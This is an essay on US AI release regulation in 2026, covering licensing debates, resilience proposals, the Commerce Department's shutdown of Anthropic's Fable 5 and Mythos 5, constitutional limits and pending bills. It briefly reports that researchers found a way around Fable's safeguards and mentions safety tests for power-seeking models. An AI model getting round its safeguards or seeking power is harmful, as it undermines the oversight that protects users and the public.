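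American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to follow up on drugs it has approved. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to study them further. But a company that will need approval for its next product has a strong reason to behave well with its current one, which gives the regulator some power over even the richest firms.

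Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval regulation works better in an industry with few companies, because the regulator can identify them all and see what they are doing. They think the cost of training might produce such an industry on its own. The concentration that Kapoor and Narayanan count as a harm of licensing may therefore be one of the conditions for making it work. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that AI may not yet meet the other conditions, especially reliable ways to measure catastrophic risk, but that regulators could learn. The federal government began regulating drugs in 1906 without the power to block them before sale, and added premarket review only in the 1930s.

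### Who else could build and test frontier models

Kapoor and Narayanan propose instead that a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits develop and evaluate the most capable models. At the costs that Ball and Ramakrishnan give, few academics or nonprofits could afford to develop them. Even if training keeps getting cheaper at the recent pace, a university with $10 million would have to wait more than three years to match today's $1 billion model, which by then would no longer be at the frontier. Rejecting licensing would not close that gap. Closing it would take public money on a scale that Kapoor and Narayanan do not discuss.

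Evaluating a model costs much less than training one, because the evaluator only needs access to it. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents this way. Bommasani and colleagues examined pymetrics under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto their research. Researchers can also study open-weight models without asking permission, but they would lose this option if a license stopped companies from publishing weights.

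But companies do not always welcome outside evaluators. Carpenter and Ezell note that many AI developers hesitate to share information about their models and have incentives to withhold it. A government could make access for independent evaluators a condition of keeping a license. Such licensing would give Kapoor and Narayanan the varied evaluators they want, although the same few companies would still build the models.

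## Resilience as the alternative, and US release controls in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan wanted outside scrutiny of AI companies without licensing them. In two more posts in June 2023, they called for transparency and independent evaluation. They argued that companies like OpenAI should report how people use and misuse their models, much as social media companies report on the posts they take down. These reports would help the public judge how much harm AI does but would not protect people from it.

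Narayanan and Kapoor turned to protecting society from AI misuse in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a long essay that compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Their main proposal is resilience, society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harm, whichever model or person causes it. A model that helps write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a swindler, so they would rely more on email filters and browser warnings than on the model's refusals. Filters work the same way whether the email came from a licensed model, a downloaded one or a person, so they don't depend on finding developers who never applied for a license.

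### Thompson's objection and the case for resilience

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan applied this idea to release restrictions in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI was changing the job market slowly but was much more worried about its dangers.

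Thompson argued that every general-purpose technology brings risks that are hard to predict from earlier ones, but that AI developers don't even know in advance what their own models will be able to do. He pointed to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and feared that AI would quickly become dangerous in many other areas. In his view, this makes AI an abnormal technology, which "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He did not specify what the regulations should be.

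Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because officials expect harm that has not yet happened. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of governing, such as by emergency declaration. A measure can have each mark to some degree, and the more extraordinary it is, the stronger its justification should be. They consider export controls on chips modest, and voluntary testing before release fairly mild.

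Their practical objection is that non-proliferation relies on a single chokepoint. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release restriction stops 90% of would-be attackers, while three separate later defenses each stop 60%. The restriction lets 10% through, and the three defenses together let through 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%. If someone then publishes an equally capable open-weight model, the restriction stops nobody, whereas if one of the three defenses collapses, the other two still stop 84%. This calculation assumes that the defenses fail independently. A model that helped an attacker with every step would weaken all three at once, which is close to what Thompson fears.

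For cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI to probe the defenses of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They also want bug bounties, which reward people for reporting security flaws, to cover more than tech companies' products. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and that governments track access to dangerous materials. Trusted experts could also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in these defenses.

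They argue that software security has already been through a similar change and held up. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected inputs until it breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

This is good evidence about software, which people can patch. It is weaker evidence about biology, and weaker still about unforeseen capabilities, since a supplier cannot screen orders for a danger nobody has thought of. But a licensing agency has the same problem, because it can refuse a model only for dangers it thought to test for. Thompson's point therefore supports letting many outsiders test a model early more than it supports any particular restriction.

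Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run, and that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also expect a rough transition. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, and government action might have reduced the damage. But since open-weight models are only months behind the most advanced ones, they think governments should urgently use any time gained to build resilience.

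Governments are unlikely to do so. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for being good at this. Software flaws also have to be patched after they are found. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, reports on flaws found by Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at this task. By late May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and 97 of the flaws, about 6%, had patches.

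### From a voluntary review to a shutdown

Mythos also pushed the government toward controlling releases. Anthropic unveiled it in early April 2026, and the White House soon asked the company not to expand access further, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The White House had no specific legal power to insist. Anthropic could have refused, but it was already on bad terms with the administration. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

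On June 2, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told the director of the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Agencies would also design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

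Another part of the order resembles Kapoor and Narayanan's list. Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. But the order relies on existing funds, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. The Service also warned that the reviews could have gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part.

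Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, use Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5, without a license from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

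The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the technique narrow and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, says Anthropic refused to fix the problem, and an unnamed White House official said the administration had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. The government has published no evidence that would settle the matter.

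Lutnick first let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on June 27. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models.

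OpenAI had a milder experience. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it launched the model to a small group of partners on June 26. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. In early August, officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered, but they had still not published it by October 13. On that date, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or even who had access to it.

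### Why critics call it licensing

"De facto licensing" means government control over model releases without a statute that creates a license. Critics with quite different politics agree that the description fits. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In an article published by the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart calls it "an ad hoc licensing regime." The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June 2 order as the real beginning of involuntary preapproval, despite the clause about licensing.

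The description fits some of these events better than others. Lutnick explicitly demanded a license in his letter, which had the same effect for Anthropic's customers as revoking Larkspur's license to operate. The delay of GPT-5.6 looked more like a license to release, except that OpenAI agreed to the delay. The Center for American Progress doubts that OpenAI agreed freely, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, though nobody knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused. None of these measures required developers to get permission to train a model.

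The shutdown met all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria. Lutnick acted before the government had publicly shown any harm from Fable, he put the burden on the developer and its customers, and he did it by letter. The review framework in the June 2 order would rank much lower on these criteria if companies could really refuse to take part.

Several of the critics want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release and object mainly to how it acted. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress would give the president temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. It warns that without such limits, an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

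Under the Atlantic Council's more detailed proposal, the Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model and could act only after CAISI, the government's own testing center, found a problem. In an emergency, officials would have to send Congress written evidence of broad harm within 48 hours. The emergency order would expire after 30 days unless they had new evidence. Under these rules, the government might still have shut down Fable, but Anthropic could have contested a written finding instead of negotiating in private for nineteen days.

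Export controls are also an awkward tool here. They usually target a particular use, such as developing a weapon, whereas Lutnick cut off an entire group of people from a general-purpose service. But a writer at Just Security had pointed out that the administration could not lawfully create mandatory licensing without an existing or new statute, and export controls let Lutnick use an existing one.

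### What the shutdown showed about enforcement

Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people could use Fable before the letter arrived, and that none of them could by the end of the evening. This is strong evidence that the US government can control a known American company that runs its models on its own servers. But officials already knew whom to write to, so the case is no evidence about the developers who worried Kapoor and Narayanan in 2023.

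Lutnick had no comparable power over Chinese developers. Around the time of the shutdown, Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code and Z.ai released GLM-5.2, both free to download. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that once similar abilities are available elsewhere, export controls can provide "friction and time," but not safety. He doesn't claim that the Chinese models matched Mythos.

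Nobody knows how many attacks the shutdown prevented. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that an earlier version, Mythos Preview, completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck, which suggests that attackers who lost Mythos had a good substitute. But Mythos 5 may have been considerably better than the preview. The terms Anthropic accepted could also prevent misuse of later models, a benefit that would come after the nineteen-day shutdown.

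Defenders lost access too. Firefox's developers had fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found in a single release, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders protested the shutdown in an open letter. Their complaint fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that restrictions can hinder resilience, but it does not show that defenders always gain more from open access, particularly when maintainers have patched so few of the flaws they already know about.

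### What the Constitution would allow

A statute would give release controls a firmer legal basis, but it would have limits of its own, which Mark and Scher (2025) examined in *Governing AI R&D* nine months before the shutdown. They favor approval regulation and conclude that an agency would need a clear grant of power from Congress. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has expected explicit authorization when an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher do not think the Defense Production Act would suffice, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense, not to restrict software.

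The First Amendment's protection of speech makes the matter less certain. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export his encryption program. The courts sided with him because programmers use source code to exchange ideas, although the ruling does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher think that training algorithms would probably get similar protection, but that model weights would not, because weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and people don't read them to learn each other's ideas.

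They advise Congress to assume strong protection anyway. A court might treat a license as a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it occurs. The law would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify any refusal. Lutnick's letter would have met these requirements poorly, since he had published no standard and gave no reasons.

Courts would also look at what the safety tests restrict. If the tests concern what a model does, such as whether it seeks power, the government may only have to show that they are substantially related to an important public interest. If the tests stop a model from giving instructions for a bioweapon, a court may see a restriction on the content of speech, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could meet even this standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian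 Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban legal training for terrorist groups without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher are less confident that every court would accept the risk of losing control of AI as a justification, because it might seem too abstract.

Speed is another difficulty. White House review of a major federal regulation can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days, and final review another 90 days. That is 210 to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. In that time, open-weight models could overtake the models the agency had in mind. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, but public comment is one of the normal processes that Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to respect.

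### The bills in Congress

In September 2026, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would come close to a licensing law. According to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026), it would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) explains that the government could block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

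As described, the proposal would give officials a veto rather than require a license. Larkspur would not need approval before releasing its model, but officials could block the release. The senators had not published a text and were still debating how much power the government should have, so this difference could disappear in the final wording.

Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on July 23. The bill would require risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with requirements that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

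This is much closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan asked for in 2023. In their 2026 essay, they count transparency and auditing among the few policies that both sides of the debate support. But audits alone would not have settled the dispute over Fable. An auditor might have found the weakness in its safeguards earlier, but an administration that wanted the model offline would still have used export controls. The Senate draft would give officials a lawful way to block a release and let the company appeal to a judge.

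Neither bill was close to passing in the fall. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.
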